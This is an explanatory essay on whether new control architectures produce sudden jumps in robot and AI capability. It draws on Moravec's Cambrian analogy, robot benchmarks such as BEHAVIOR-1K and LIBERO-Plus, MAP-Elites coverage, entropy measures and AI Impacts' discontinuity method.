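# Do new control architectures cause sudden jumps in what robots and AI systems can do?

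## The claim that computer control transformed robot behaviour

Around 1970, two research groups in California, one at Stanford University and one at the nearby institute SRI, linked mobile robots by radio to room-sized computers. Earlier mobile robots had run on a pair of vacuum tubes or a few dozen transistors, so a light or a touch led almost directly to a movement. The new robots took in television pictures and made millions of calculations before they acted. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, likened this change to the Cambrian explosion, the burst of animal evolution more than 500 million years ago. He wrote that animals with nervous systems "blew the lid on biological behavioral complexity" and that computer control "did the same for robots".

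Moravec matched robots to organisms of increasing complexity. He put the light-seeking robots of 1950 level with bacteria, which also move towards or away from a stimulus, and a corridor-roaming robot of the early 1960s level with *Paramecium*, a large single cell that hunts bacteria. He put the computer-controlled robots level with the first animals with nerves. The "lid" is presumably the upper limit on complexity. Moravec thought this limit mostly creeps upward, in evolution and technology alike, as slightly more complicated designs occasionally succeed, but that the lid flew off around 1970. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) had already made a looser comparison, in which machinery without computers was as flexible as single-celled organisms and the best computer-controlled robots resembled the simpler invertebrates.

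Engineers have since changed how they control machines several times. They have built robots from layers of simple reflexes, replaced hand-written programs with neural networks (programs that learn their behaviour through training), and wrapped language models in software that lets them use tools and act over many steps. If a new form of control can by itself suddenly expand what a machine can do, past progress is a poor guide to what will follow the next one. Trends in computer speed and motor quality are more useful for prediction if those were what expanded machines' abilities.

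### Architecture, controller and range

In *Transitions in cognitive evolution* (2023), the biologist Andrew Barron and the philosophers Marta Halina and Colin Klein define a system's architecture as the basic operations, representations, memory and control flow from which it can build its computations. Control flow is the route information takes through the system from sensing to action. They had brains in mind but note that the idea also applies to other information-processing systems. A robot's *control architecture* is its architecture in this sense.

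A *controller* is one particular circuit, program or trained network. A toy car that turns away from whatever touches it has an architecture with no memory, because its action depends only on the present touch. Making it turn left instead of right changes the controller but not the architecture. The architecture changes if the car also records where it has bumped into things and checks that record before each turn.

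*Behavioural range* is the set of distinct things a system can do, across tasks and circumstances. A *step change* is a rise in that range far larger than the earlier trend predicts for the same period. Moravec's sentence asserts a similar jump, but in complexity, which need not rise together with behavioural range. The Stanford robot followed white lines on the ground. Moravec points out that a much simpler machine could track a line marked with lights, and that the hard part was doing it by ordinary daylight or lamplight from a camera mounted high up. The control had become far more complex, but an onlooker would still have seen a robot following a line, although it could now do so in more circumstances.

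Range needs to be divided further into possible, demonstrated and reliable range. Climbing stairs is in a robot's *possible range* if some controller with its architecture could get its body up them, even if nobody has written or trained that controller. It is in the *demonstrated range* if the robot has climbed a staircase at least once, even after many failed attempts. It is in the *reliable range* only if the robot climbs ordinary staircases repeatedly, at a stated success rate.

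For Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), a reporter asked Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics and Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston Dynamics, whether the two firms' humanoid robots could handle any set of stairs or any doorway. "Not reliably," said Hurst. Kuindersma did not think the problem was "totally solved". Both firms' robots could probably handle a particular staircase or door. Public footage makes this difference hard to see, because companies looking for investment show "only the highlights reel", as James Vincent put it on the American radio programme Science Friday.

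Vincent added that a human with a headset and hand controls may be steering the robot in such a film. In that case, the film would show only what the robot's body can do. Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, told Quanta Magazine that present hardware is "incredibly capable" when a person operates it remotely, so the motors and joints permit much more than the robots do on their own. Teleoperation cannot show whether any controller built on present architectures could match the human operator.

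### What else changes at the same time

New architectures are rarely introduced without other changes. The table compares the two episodes mentioned so far and lists what else changed in each.

| | Computer control, around 1970 | Humanoid robots, 2015 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | From a few tubes or transistors to mainframes | Neural networks on fast graphics chips |
| Sensors | From a few light, touch or sonar signals to television images | Electric motors that double as force sensors |
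| Body | From self-contained machines to big ones on a radio link | From heavy hydraulics to light, springy electric drive |
| Training data | Little or none; people wrote the programs | Simulated practice, video, human demonstrations |
| Effort | Cold War money for artificial intelligence, fading by the 1970s | Start-ups and large manufacturers building for sale |

Both of the computer-controlled robots that Moravec describes from around 1970 had cameras, and the earlier robots did not, so his comparison does not separate the effect of the computer from that of the camera. The robots of 1950 acted on two or three distinctions of light and touch, the later transistor robot on a few dozen signals, and the computer-controlled pair on images of thousands of pixels. A machine that sees can do things that a machine that only detects brightness cannot, whatever processes the signal. Moravec's article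 does include robots that combined a computer with sonar instead of a camera, but they date from the 1990s and ran on much faster machines, so they cannot show what the computer alone contributed in 1970. The camera would, however, have been of little use without a computer, because nothing built from a few dozen transistors could have extracted much information from a television picture.

The effects of control and hardware are also hard to separate in the recent history of walking robots. Reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by trial and error, was already an old technique when it transformed robot walking. Sangbae Kim of MIT told Quanta Magazine that people had tried it before, but with conventional motors "the robot just breaks" whenever the learned behaviour goes slightly wrong. His group's motors give a little under impact, so the robot survives its mistakes. Kim said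 reinforcement learning solved much of the problem of two-legged walking, "but the hardware was the enabler".

If Kim is right, most of the improvement required both the learned controller and the new motors, so it makes little sense to ask what share the controller contributed. The robot breaks if the new controller runs on the old motors, and it walks somewhat better if the old controller runs on the new ones. An experimenter can test the effect of architecture by changing it alone while holding the body, sensors, data and computing power fixed, but these have almost never stayed fixed when architectures changed in the past.

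### Four explanations of the jumps

Moravec's sentence about the lid, taken by itself, attributes the change to *architecture*, meaning that a new way of organising control makes new behaviour possible. Barron and colleagues develop this idea most carefully, for animals. They distinguish five architectures, from diffuse nerve nets to the human brain, and argue that each move from one to another changed what could evolve afterwards. They had to explain why such a change would happen, since natural selection cannot favour a trait for its future benefits. If a new capacity was useful immediately, ordinary selection explains it and calling it a major transition adds nothing, but if it helped only distant descendants, its first appearance is unexplained. They answer that the architecture changed for a mundane reason, usually to do an existing job with less energy, and that the new possibilities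 were a by-product. For example, a network that feeds its output back into itself saves tissue, because it can do with repeated passes what a one-way network needs extra layers to do. The feedback also provides a form of short-term memory, which later generations can put to use.

Animals on either side of such a transition may therefore behave almost alike. Barron and colleagues accept this, concluding that transitions need not be sudden or dramatic and need not immediately change what an organism can do. Their claim is about the range of abilities an architecture makes possible, and it does not support the abruptness in Moravec's version. Unlike natural selection, engineers can adopt an architecture for what it will allow later and deliberately search for those uses. The delay between an ability becoming possible and being demonstrated should therefore be shorter in machines, though how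 much shorter is an empirical question.

Roboticists still argue over architecture in these terms. The most popular architecture for general-purpose robots is currently the vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into movements. Frank Park, author of a standard robotics textbook, told Quanta Magazine that this architecture is "just all wrong" because force and acceleration are not part of its foundation. Tedrake, by contrast, has argued for collecting large amounts of data and training large models on it.

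Moravec's main argument in 2000 was about computing power, which fits awkwardly with his remark on the Cambrian. Many robot tasks that had been hopeless in the 1970s and 1980s began to work in the 1990s, and he asked, "Why suddenly now?" He answered that the computers available to research robots had stayed at about one MIPS (a million instructions per second) for decades and then, from about 1990, became a thousand times faster in ten years. Prices had been falling throughout, but laboratories had used the savings to buy cheaper machines and more of them. On the older machines, a single image filled the memory and took hours to analyse properly. Artificial intelligence researchers had commonly believed that an ordinary computer with the right program could manage any human skill, and Moravec thought robotics had shown this was wrong. He wrote that steady engineering on faster machines would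 be enough, without great theories or insights.

This is better evidence than most of what the history of robotics offers. By Moravec's account, little happened during the two or three decades when programs changed but computing power stood still. Then computing power rose and a lot happened, on machines that were still ordinary programmable computers. The comparison is not clean, though, because Moravec also reports that in 1992 his own laboratory found shortcuts that cut the computation needed to build three-dimensional maps a hundredfold, a software gain not far short of the decade's hardware gain. He also wrongly expected that, perhaps by 2010, robots with about 5,000 MIPS would be programmable for almost any simple chore. Computers passed that speed long ago, yet Hurst's "not reliably" dates from 2026. Lack of speed may have held robots back in 1985 without being the only obstacle.

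Gill Pratt, who ran the DARPA Robotics Challenge, emphasised several technologies reinforcing one another. The challenge was a contest in which the American defence research agency had robots drive a car, climb stairs and turn valves. Pratt (2015), in *Is a Cambrian Explosion Coming for Robotics?*, used the same episode of evolution as Moravec but focused on a different possible cause, the evolution of vision, which let animals hunt and find mates far better. For robots, he listed eight trends in the underlying technology, including computing, batteries, wireless links and data storage. He added two newer methods, deep learning (training many-layered neural networks) and "cloud robotics", in which robots pool what they have learned over the internet. He thought that together they could start "a virtuous cycle of explosive growth".

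In a passage quoted in the blog post *A Robot Cambrian Explosion*, Pratt describes a robot that searches a large store of past experiences for one that matches its situation, instead of following rules that a programmer has written for each circumstance. He estimates that people pass information to each other at about 10 bits per second and machines at over a billion, so robots can share what they learn with all other robots almost at once. Each additional robot then makes all the others more capable. Moravec had imagined a similar commercial process, a "mutually reinforcing spiral" of capability, sales and manufacturing quality.

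Pratt wrote that the cycle would start only once someone had dealt with what he called the "generalizable knowledge representation problem", as the blog Afflictor reported. A robot's stored experience of one door is of little use unless the robot can apply it to a different door. He gave no date, because "the timing of tipping points is hard to predict", as he put it in a passage that the science magazine Discover quoted. This caution is reasonable, but it also means that a decade without rapid progress would not count against his prediction. In 2026 the Toyota Research Institute, which Pratt heads, summarised his latest views in *Humanoid Robots Hit a Turning Point as Their Brains Catch Up*. He sees robots advancing as their software improves, with reasoning, limited data and hype still obstacles. The biological comparison is also difficult because the Cambrian explosion multiplied the *kinds*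 of animal, while Pratt's cycle could produce millions of robots without much increasing the number of different things robots do.

The sceptical explanation is that there may have been no jump, only the appearance of one produced by sparse data or the choice of measure. Moravec's own list contains a handful of notable robots, roughly one for each decade between 1950 and 2000, and almost any steady growth will look like a series of leaps when sampled every ten years. He also graded the robots by likening them to organisms rather than by counting what they could do, so the distance between a *Paramecium* and an early animal depends on the reader's judgement.

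His account of the market illustrates the other danger. Buyers of industrial robots rejected machines that worked perfectly for a month and then got lost or fell down the stairs, but tolerated one that went six months between mishaps. Suppose engineers lengthen that interval by a month every year. The interval then grows steadily, but sales stay near zero for years before rising sharply. That sudden rise is real, but it gives no reason to look for a sudden cause. This scepticism has limits, because a record with one data point per decade can hide a true jump as easily as it can suggest a false one. More cases would help, and Discover reported in 2015 that some artificial intelligence researchers were paying $50 to $500 for historical examples of abrupt technological leaps.

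### The tension inside Moravec's article

Moravec credits computer control with transforming robots, but a few paragraphs earlier he describes how little it achieved. Early computers could roughly match a human beginner's reasoning in very narrow tasks. When people programmed them to control a robot's eyes and arms, the computers took hours to find and grasp a few wooden blocks, and often failed. Moravec writes that matters "did not improve substantially for decades".

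The two statements do not directly contradict each other, since one concerns mobile robots and the other mostly concerns reasoning programs and mechanical arms. A sudden jump in ability can also be followed by a long period of little progress. But such a period fits poorly with the Cambrian comparison, because animals went on to exploit the possibilities that nervous systems created, while robots did little with their new architecture for twenty years after gaining it in about 1970.

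The claim is clearer when "behaviour" is divided into the three ranges. The possible range probably did jump, because a programmable computer will run any program that fits its memory and the time available. The demonstrated range gained some striking feats. The reliable range barely grew, with an exception or two. In his lecture slides, Moravec wrote that the *Stanford Cart* followed lines "quite reliably", but that *SRI's Shakey* located large objects and planned actions "alas unreliably". In 2000, most automatic vehicles in factories still steered by wires buried under the floor, a technique from the 1960s.

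## How the range of behaviour is measured

Moravec ranked robots by comparing them to organisms, which gives other observers no number to check. Researchers can get a number in four main ways: counting the behaviours they see, scoring a robot on a fixed set of tasks, mapping how much of a space of possible behaviours it reaches, or calculating how much statistical structure its movements have. These methods can rank the same two machines in opposite orders.

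### Counting listed behaviours

Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, describe a species with an *ethogram*, a list of the things its members do. An observer watches the animals for many hours and adds a name and definition for each recognisable action that the list doesn't already cover. The number of entries in the finished list is the repertoire size.

In 2003 the cognitive scientist Mark Changizi used ethograms published around the middle of the twentieth century to compare mammals' repertoire sizes with their brain sizes and numbers of muscle types. Muscle types matter here because a body with more kinds of muscle can make more kinds of movement, whatever controls it. Changizi later reported in *Neuroscientist's Embarrassment* (2010) that repertoire size correlated strongly with relative brain size (brain size corrected for body size) but not with absolute brain size. A cow's brain,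 for example, is several times heavier than a macaque's but small for its body. The correlation concerns brain size, so it is at best indirect evidence about how brain organisation matters.

The method's main fault is that the count depends on how finely the observer divides behaviour. Suppose an observer lists five behaviours for a cat (stalk, pounce, eat, groom, sleep) and five for a dog (chase, dig, eat, groom, sleep). If a colleague splits the cat's grooming into licking and scratching, the cat's count rises to six, although neither animal has done anything new. A fair comparison requires the same level of detail for both animals, which ethograms from a scattered literature don't guarantee. If people who study large-brained mammals also tend to describe them in finer detail, part of Changizi's correlation comes from how observers describe the animals. Watching an animal for longer also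 lengthens its list, since rare behaviours take time to appear.

### Scoring robots on a set of tasks

Roboticists mostly avoid the splitting problem by fixing the list of tasks in advance. BEHAVIOR-1K, for example, is a collection of 1,000 household activities for simulated robots. It spans 50 interactive scenes and over 10,000 objects, according to *Openpi Comet* (2025), a report on one entry in the yearly BEHAVIOR Challenge. The contest used 50 of the activities in 2025 and 100 in 2026, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. People first steer a simulated two-armed, wheeled robot through each task 200 times, which for 2026 produced 20,000 demonstrations totalling about 1,950 hours. Teams train their controllers on these demonstrations, and the robot then attempts several variations of each task under a time limit.

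*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) explains that an attempt scores 1 if it meets every goal condition and otherwise scores the fraction it met. The Q-score is the average over attempts, and then over tasks. A robot that put away three of the four cups it was given would score 0.75 without completing the task. According to BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*, the organisers rank entries by Q-score because partial credit gives a smoother and more reliable comparison than a plain count of successes.

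*WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the 2026 runner-up's report, includes the official results from both years.

| Entry | Tasks | Time limit, as a multiple of human time | Q-score | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 winner | 50 | 2.0 | 0.260 | 12.4% |
| 2026 runner-up | 100 | 1.5 | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| 2026 winner | 100 | 1.5 | 0.683 | 48.2% |

The best Q-score more than doubled in a year, but the test also changed. The organisers added tasks, increased the number of houses from three to seven and shortened the time limit. Easier new tasks cannot explain most of the rise, because in its makers' own trials the runner-up scored 0.588 on the 50 old tasks, not far below its 0.639 on the new ones. Larchenko's team, which had won in 2025, improved less, raising the score of its learned controller on the 50 old tasks from 0.260 to 0.371.

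Robots with the same average success rate can differ in how many tasks they can do. Suppose a specialist robot always completes five of ten tasks and never the other five, while an erratic robot completes each of the ten half the time. Both average 50%. If "reliable" means succeeding at least nine times out of ten, the specialist has a reliable range of five tasks and the erratic robot has none. But if each robot attempts every task ten times and we count the tasks it completes at least once, the erratic robot will almost certainly have a demonstrated range of ten, twice the specialist's. Its chance of failing a given task all ten times is only 1 in 1,024.

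Real robots combine both patterns. The learned controller of Larchenko and colleagues averaged 0.392 over the 100 tasks, scoring at least 0.75 on 13 of them and zero on 8. A fixed version of the system built by He and colleagues completed 40.9% of attempts in their own trials. The figure rose to 79.5% when they took the best result any version had ever achieved on each variation of each task. They call this an optimistic upper bound because no single controller achieved it. It approximates the demonstrated range of the whole project, while the 40.9% approximates the reliability of a single controller.

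A suite also covers only the tasks its designers chose. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) introduced a suite of ten household and industrial tasks. A language model practises each task five times with a simulated humanoid, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and then attempts the task in ten new scenes. Laurente-Ticong reported in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the best of nine models, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 71.0 out of 100 with partial credit and completed 61 of its 100 attempts. All nine earned full marks for steering around packages in a warehouse, but none got any laundry into the washing machine. If the designers replaced the warehouse task with a second laundry task, every model's average could fall by up to ten points without any change in the models.

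Success rates also leave out how a robot succeeds. Laurente-Ticong reported that in every successful attempt to put a box on a shelf, the humanoid squeezed the box between its palms and never closed its fingers around it. An ethologist would have listed squeezing and noted that grasping was missing.

#### Moving the camera, the objects or the words

High scores can also depend on test conditions that closely match the training conditions. LIBERO is an older test suite in which a simulated arm moves objects. Recent controllers score close to the maximum on it, and Larchenko and colleagues cite success rates of 94% to 96% for one of them. LIBERO-Plus modifies the same tasks in seven ways. *Afford-VLA* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to train a controller on the original LIBERO data and then test it, without retraining, on 10,030 modified tasks.

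The table gives success rates for three vision-language-action models. The results for OpenVLA and its successor OpenVLA-OFT come from *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), and those for MCF-Proto from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026).

| What changes | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | MCF-Proto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's starting posture | 3.5% | 31.9% | 66.0% |
| Camera position | 0.8% | 56.4% | 69.7% |
| Placement of objects, or extra objects | 28.5% | 74.2% | 82.1% |
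| Wording of the instruction | 23.0% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Noise in the camera image | 15.2% | 75.8% | 84.0% |
| Lighting | 8.1% | 88.7% | 98.3% |
| Background | 34.8% | 93.3% | 93.3% |

*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares fourteen models. π0.5, on which Larchenko's team built its entry, has the highest overall score, at 84.6%. The two newer models in the table cope well with a new background or new lighting, which don't change the required movement. They do worst when the arm starts in a different posture or the camera is in a different place, so that the same picture no longer calls for the same movement. This pattern suggests that they have partly learned particular movements rather than a more general skill of reaching for an object wherever it is.

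Results on reworded instructions need more careful reading, because a robot that ignored its instructions and guessed the task from the scene would pass easily. The rewording keeps the meaning, and *Libra-VLA* (2026) gives the example of "grasp" in place of "pick up". OpenVLA-OFT completes 99.0% of the reworded tasks in LIBERO's Object group but only 53.2% in the Goal group, where the objects and their layout stay the same from task to task and only the instruction identifies the goal. General difficulty does not explain the low score, since OpenVLA-OFT completes 92.5% of the Goal tasks when only the background changes. It probably relies on the scene where possible and has trouble with unfamiliar words when it needs the instruction to identify the task.

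#### Comparing controllers on real robots

Simulators repeat a test exactly but only approximate the physical world. To compare controllers on real arms, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, recruited evaluators at seven universities who all used the same type of arm. A central computer assigns an evaluator two controllers at random without revealing their names. The evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction, runs both controllers from closely matched starting positions, scores each one's progress from 0 to 100 and states which performed better. The simplest way to turn such preferences into a ranking, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each controller an ability θ and sets

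P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B)).

Two equally able controllers each win half their comparisons, and a controller that leads by one unit wins 73%. Atreya and colleagues added terms for task difficulty. They ranked seven controllers using 612 comparisons, and also ranked them by running all seven on every task. The ranking from the comparisons was closer to the ranking from the full set of runs than the ranking from a conventional test on 17 fixed tasks was.

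This method ranks controllers well, but it does not measure range. The formula uses only differences in ability, so adding ten to every θ leaves the predictions unchanged, and no value of θ corresponds to a number of tasks. Evaluators also often gave two controllers the same progress score but still preferred one, for example because it moved faster. The strongest controller in the 2025 pool was a version of the π0-FAST model. π0-FAST now ranks eighteenth on RoboLab, a simulated suite, with 98 successes in 420 attempts on one set of tests. According to NVIDIA, RoboLab's ranking correlates strongly with RoboArena's.

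Volunteer evaluation can also be abused. Pertsch (2026) announced in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* that the maintainers had found some evidence of manipulation and had taken steps against it. The blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes teams that volunteered as evaluators but often left assigned comparisons unfinished. Evaluators who can abandon comparisons could keep only the favourable ones.

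### Covering a space of behaviours

A researcher can also treat each behaviour as a point in a space and measure how much of that space a robot reaches. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) introduced MAP-Elites, a simple algorithm for this that searches for the best solution of each kind instead of the single best overall.

1. The researcher picks the axes of the space, such as distance travelled and direction of travel, and divides it into cells. She also picks a measure of quality, such as low energy use.
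2. The program generates some random controllers, runs each one, and notes its quality and the cell in which its behaviour falls.
3. If that cell is empty, or if the new controller is better than the one already there, the program stores the new controller in the cell. Otherwise it discards it.
4. The program picks a filled cell at random, copies the controller in it with small random changes, runs the copy and files it by the same rule.
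5. It repeats step 4 many thousands of times. *Coverage* is the number of filled cells divided by the number of all cells.

The filled grid is a stock of different working behaviours, to which a robot can turn when its usual one stops working.

A grid of this kind can also compare two finished controllers. Take the toy car that turns away from whatever touches it, and a second car that also remembers where it has bumped into things and therefore gives up on a dead end sooner. Each car runs for one minute from many starting points, and the researcher marks the cell in which each run ends. With invented results, the grid might look like this:

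| Distance from the start | Ends to the left | Ends straight ahead | Ends to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 m | neither | both cars | neither |
| 5 to 10 m | both cars | neither | both cars |
| Less than 5 m | car with memory | neither | car with memory |

The car without memory fills three of the nine cells (33%) and the car with memory fills five (56%). If the researcher merges the two lower rows, both cars fill three of six cells and the difference disappears. The method's main fault is that its results depend on the choice of axes and cells. Ethograms have a similar fault, since their results depend on how finely behaviour is described, but a published grid at least applies the same divisions to every machine. Adding axes to capture more kinds of difference soon becomes impractical, because with ten divisions on each axis, two axes make 100 cells and six make a million.

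Coverage comes closer than the other measures to isolating the effect of an architecture. A researcher can run MAP-Elites twice on the same simulated body, once with controllers that lack memory and once with controllers that have it, and compare the grids. Each filled cell shows that the architecture can produce that behaviour. An empty cell is only weak evidence that it can't, because the behaviour may be impossible for that body or the search may have missed it.

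### Measuring structure with information theory

Moravec wrote about the complexity of behaviour, and information theory offers exact definitions of two properties that people tend to confuse under that name. The observer first turns behaviour into symbols, for instance by writing down whether each turn a robot makes is to the left or the right. The *block entropy* H(n) is the average uncertainty, in bits, about a run of n successive symbols:

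H(n) = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum goes over all possible runs of length n and p is the probability of each. The difference H(n) − H(n−1) is the uncertainty that remains about the next symbol once the observer knows the n−1 symbols before it. As n grows, this difference settles at a value h, the *entropy rate*, which measures how unpredictable the behaviour remains however long one has watched.

Someone who has watched only briefly will usually find the behaviour more random than it is, because the longer patterns have not yet shown themselves. The *excess entropy* E adds up these overestimates (with H(0) set to zero):

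E = Σ [H(n) − H(n−1) − h], for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

*The Organization of Intrinsic Computation* (2008) uses the entropy rate to measure randomness and excess entropy to measure structure. Three robots that only turn left or right illustrate the difference.

| How the robot chooses its turns | H(1) | H(2) | H(3) | Entropy rate | Excess entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a fair coin | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 bit per step | 0 bits |
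| Strictly alternates left and right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits per step | 1 bit |
| Always turns left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits per step | 0 bits |

Each turn of the coin-tossing robot adds one full bit of uncertainty. Past turns do not help to predict the next one, so an observer who has just arrived already estimates the randomness correctly, and the overestimates sum to zero. With the alternating robot, an observer who arrives at a random moment has one bit of uncertainty about the first turn but can predict every turn after it. The overestimate is therefore one bit at the first step, which is the information about where the robot is in its cycle, and zero from then on.

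The coin-tossing robot is the least predictable of the three, but its behaviour has no more structure than that of the robot that always turns left. An engineer who measured complexity by entropy rate would give a robot a higher score after replacing its carefully designed controller with a random switch.

Excess entropy avoids this mistake but does not measure range either. A routine that repeats every p steps has an excess entropy of log₂ p bits, so a loop of 8 steps has 3 bits, and a music box that only repeats one tune of 1,024 notes has 10. The surroundings also affect both measures, because a robot that follows a person moves more randomly if the person does. Neither measure can identify an architecture, because two controllers with quite different designs get the same values if they produce the same sequence. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* points out that information theory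 cannot specify how a source organises its memory, which requires the theory of computation instead. Estimates also need long recordings, because there are more than a million possible sequences of just 20 left or right turns.

### Which range each measure captures

An ethogram records demonstrated range, because observers can list a behaviour after seeing it clearly once. A task suite measures reliable range if researchers report a success rate for each task, and demonstrated range if they require only one success. MAP-Elites searches across many controllers, so it gives a lower bound on possible range. The cells that a single finished controller fills are part of that controller's demonstrated range. The information measures describe the structure of demonstrated behaviour but do not count how many different things a machine does.

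| Measure | Range it captures | Use on robots of 1950 and of today |
|---|---|---|
| Listed behaviours | Demonstrated | Yes, from films and descriptions, if one observer lists both |
| Task suite | Reliable or demonstrated | Only for tasks that both bodies can attempt |
| Coverage | Possible (many controllers) or demonstrated (one) | Yes, with rebuilt or simulated bodies and shared axes |
| Entropy rate and excess entropy | None; they measure structure | Yes, given long recordings in the same symbols |

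The most practical way to compare machines across seventy-five years is probably a list of behaviours, written at the same level of detail for every machine, with a success rate for each behaviour that someone can test. For example, an experimenter could test "moves to a light" on a rebuilt robot of 1950 and on a current humanoid, in the same room with the same obstacles. A BEHAVIOR score would not be useful here, because the 1950 robot has no arms and would score zero for cooking a meal whatever its controller.

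## How a sudden change is told from a gradual one

A list of robot behaviours with success rates would show how much their range has grown, but whether it grew suddenly depends on how fast it was growing before. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how artificial intelligence may develop, has done the most to make this comparison exact. The group paid for examples of abrupt leaps in 2015 and spent several years checking candidates against historical records.

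### Counting the years that arrived at once

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the calculation. The researchers pick a metric, such as the speed of the fastest Atlantic crossing, and collect its successive records. At each new record they estimate how fast the metric had been rising until then. Dividing the latest advance by that rate gives the number of years it would have taken at the old pace. They subtract the years that actually passed, and the remainder is the *discontinuity size*, the number of years of progress that arrived at once:

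discontinuity size = (new record − last record) / old yearly rate − years since the last record.

Suppose the best score on some test has been rising by 2 points a year and stood at 60 last year. The trend predicts 62 this year, but a new machine scores 92. The extra 30 points would have taken another 15 years at the old rate, so the machine is 15 years early.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is worth 10 to 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and large if it is worth 100 or more. A discontinuity is *robust* if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point falls well outside it. A point with fewer than two predecessors does not qualify, because there is no earlier trend to compare it with.

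*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports results for 37 technological trends. Ten events produced large robust discontinuities: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, a German long-range gun of the First World War, the intercontinental missile and a ceramic superconductor. Five more produced moderate robust discontinuities. About a third of the trends contained a large robust discontinuity, but this overstates how common such discontinuities are, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain one.

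The two trends from artificial intelligence contained no sudden jumps. The ratings of chess programs rose so smoothly that a point four years ahead of trend stands out. AlexNet, a neural network that labelled photographs in the 2012 ImageNet contest, is closer to a change of architecture, but it was only a few years ahead of the earlier results. Those results covered just two years, so they hardly establish a trend.

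Some of the ten large jumps look less sudden when one examines how the new technology developed. Aeroplanes became faster and flew further from 1903 onwards, but none could set an Atlantic record until one had the range to cross. The first to do so, in 1919, averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Sixteen years of progress in aviation therefore appeared in the Atlantic record as a single jump, which AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) counts as 351 years of progress in its series for military loads. A new control architecture could also produce a sudden jump after years of steady improvement during which it was worse than the old one.

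A technology can also change the rate of progress, with or without a jump. Grace counted 15 trends with a fairly sharp change of rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The aircraft that took the airspeed record in 1956 was only 19 years ahead of trend, but the record then rose by 129 miles per hour a year instead of 16. In Barron and colleagues' account of animal brains, a new architecture brings most of its benefits in later generations, which would also produce a change of rate more than a jump.

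### Where the calculation can mislead

Whether a change looks sudden can depend on the metric. The first transatlantic cable was 2,085 years ahead of the previous trend in the time needed to send a 140-character message. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. On a broader measure of telecommunications, capacity multiplied by distance, AI Impacts found no discontinuity between 1840 and 2015. Trends in single features of products, such as the size of ships, had an average of 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for other trends. This may be because a determined builder can improve one feature at the expense of the rest. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. The height of a robot's jump is probably a single-feature metric, unlike the share of household chores it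 can finish.

Missing early data can make gradual progress look like a sudden jump. Two obscure cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of the earlier trend, but AI Impacts suspects that better earlier machines left no record. Moravec's list could mislead in the same way because it has only about one robot per decade.

The researcher must also choose a curve. A metric might stand at 10 in 1990, 20 in 2000 and 40 in 2010, and then reach 100 in 2011. That last record is about 12 years early on a curve that doubles every decade, and 39 years early on a straight line drawn from 1990 to 2010. AI Impacts normally considers only these two shapes. By that method the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early, but Grace notes that warship size had been following an even steeper curve, on which the ship was only 11 or 13 years early.

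Finally, this method divides a jump's excess over the trend by the old rate of progress, so a slow trend inflates the result. An excess of 30 points equals 15 years of progress if the metric had been rising by 2 points a year, and 300 years if it had been rising by 0.1 points a year. Almost any improvement after a long standstill therefore counts as a large discontinuity. Robotics is prone to this problem because, by Moravec's account, some of its abilities hardly improved for decades. In a fast-moving field, the method has the opposite bias, and a machine can transform the field without being ten years ahead of the trend.

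### How a pass mark creates a jump

Even with good data and the right curve, a metric that gives no partial credit can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. If a robot must get 20 steps right to clear a table, and each step succeeds with probability p regardless of the earlier steps, it clears the table with probability p²⁰.

| Success per step | Steps right out of 20, on average | Whole task completed | Longest task completed at least half the time |
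|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 | 12% | 6 steps |
| 95% | 19 | 36% | 13 steps |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% | 68 steps |

A graph of correct steps rises slowly from 18 to almost 20, while a graph of cleared tables shows the robot going from nearly useless to fairly dependable. Both are accurate, and the second matters more to anyone who wants the table cleared. It shows a rapid rise in reliable range, but this is no evidence that anything in the controller changed abruptly.

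The last column uses a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), in which a system has probability s of completing a task of length ln(s) / ln(p). The paper presents the formula as an illustration, because it assumes that p stays constant and that mistakes are never corrected. To see how real systems differ, the researchers gave language models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of this group fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later. A robot that repeats its own mistakes would do worse than the table shows, and one that notices a dropped cup and picks it up would do better.

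Small tests make the jump look even sharper. A robot that clears the table once in 200 attempts on average will probably fail every attempt in a test of 100, and an observer may conclude that it cannot do the task at all.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

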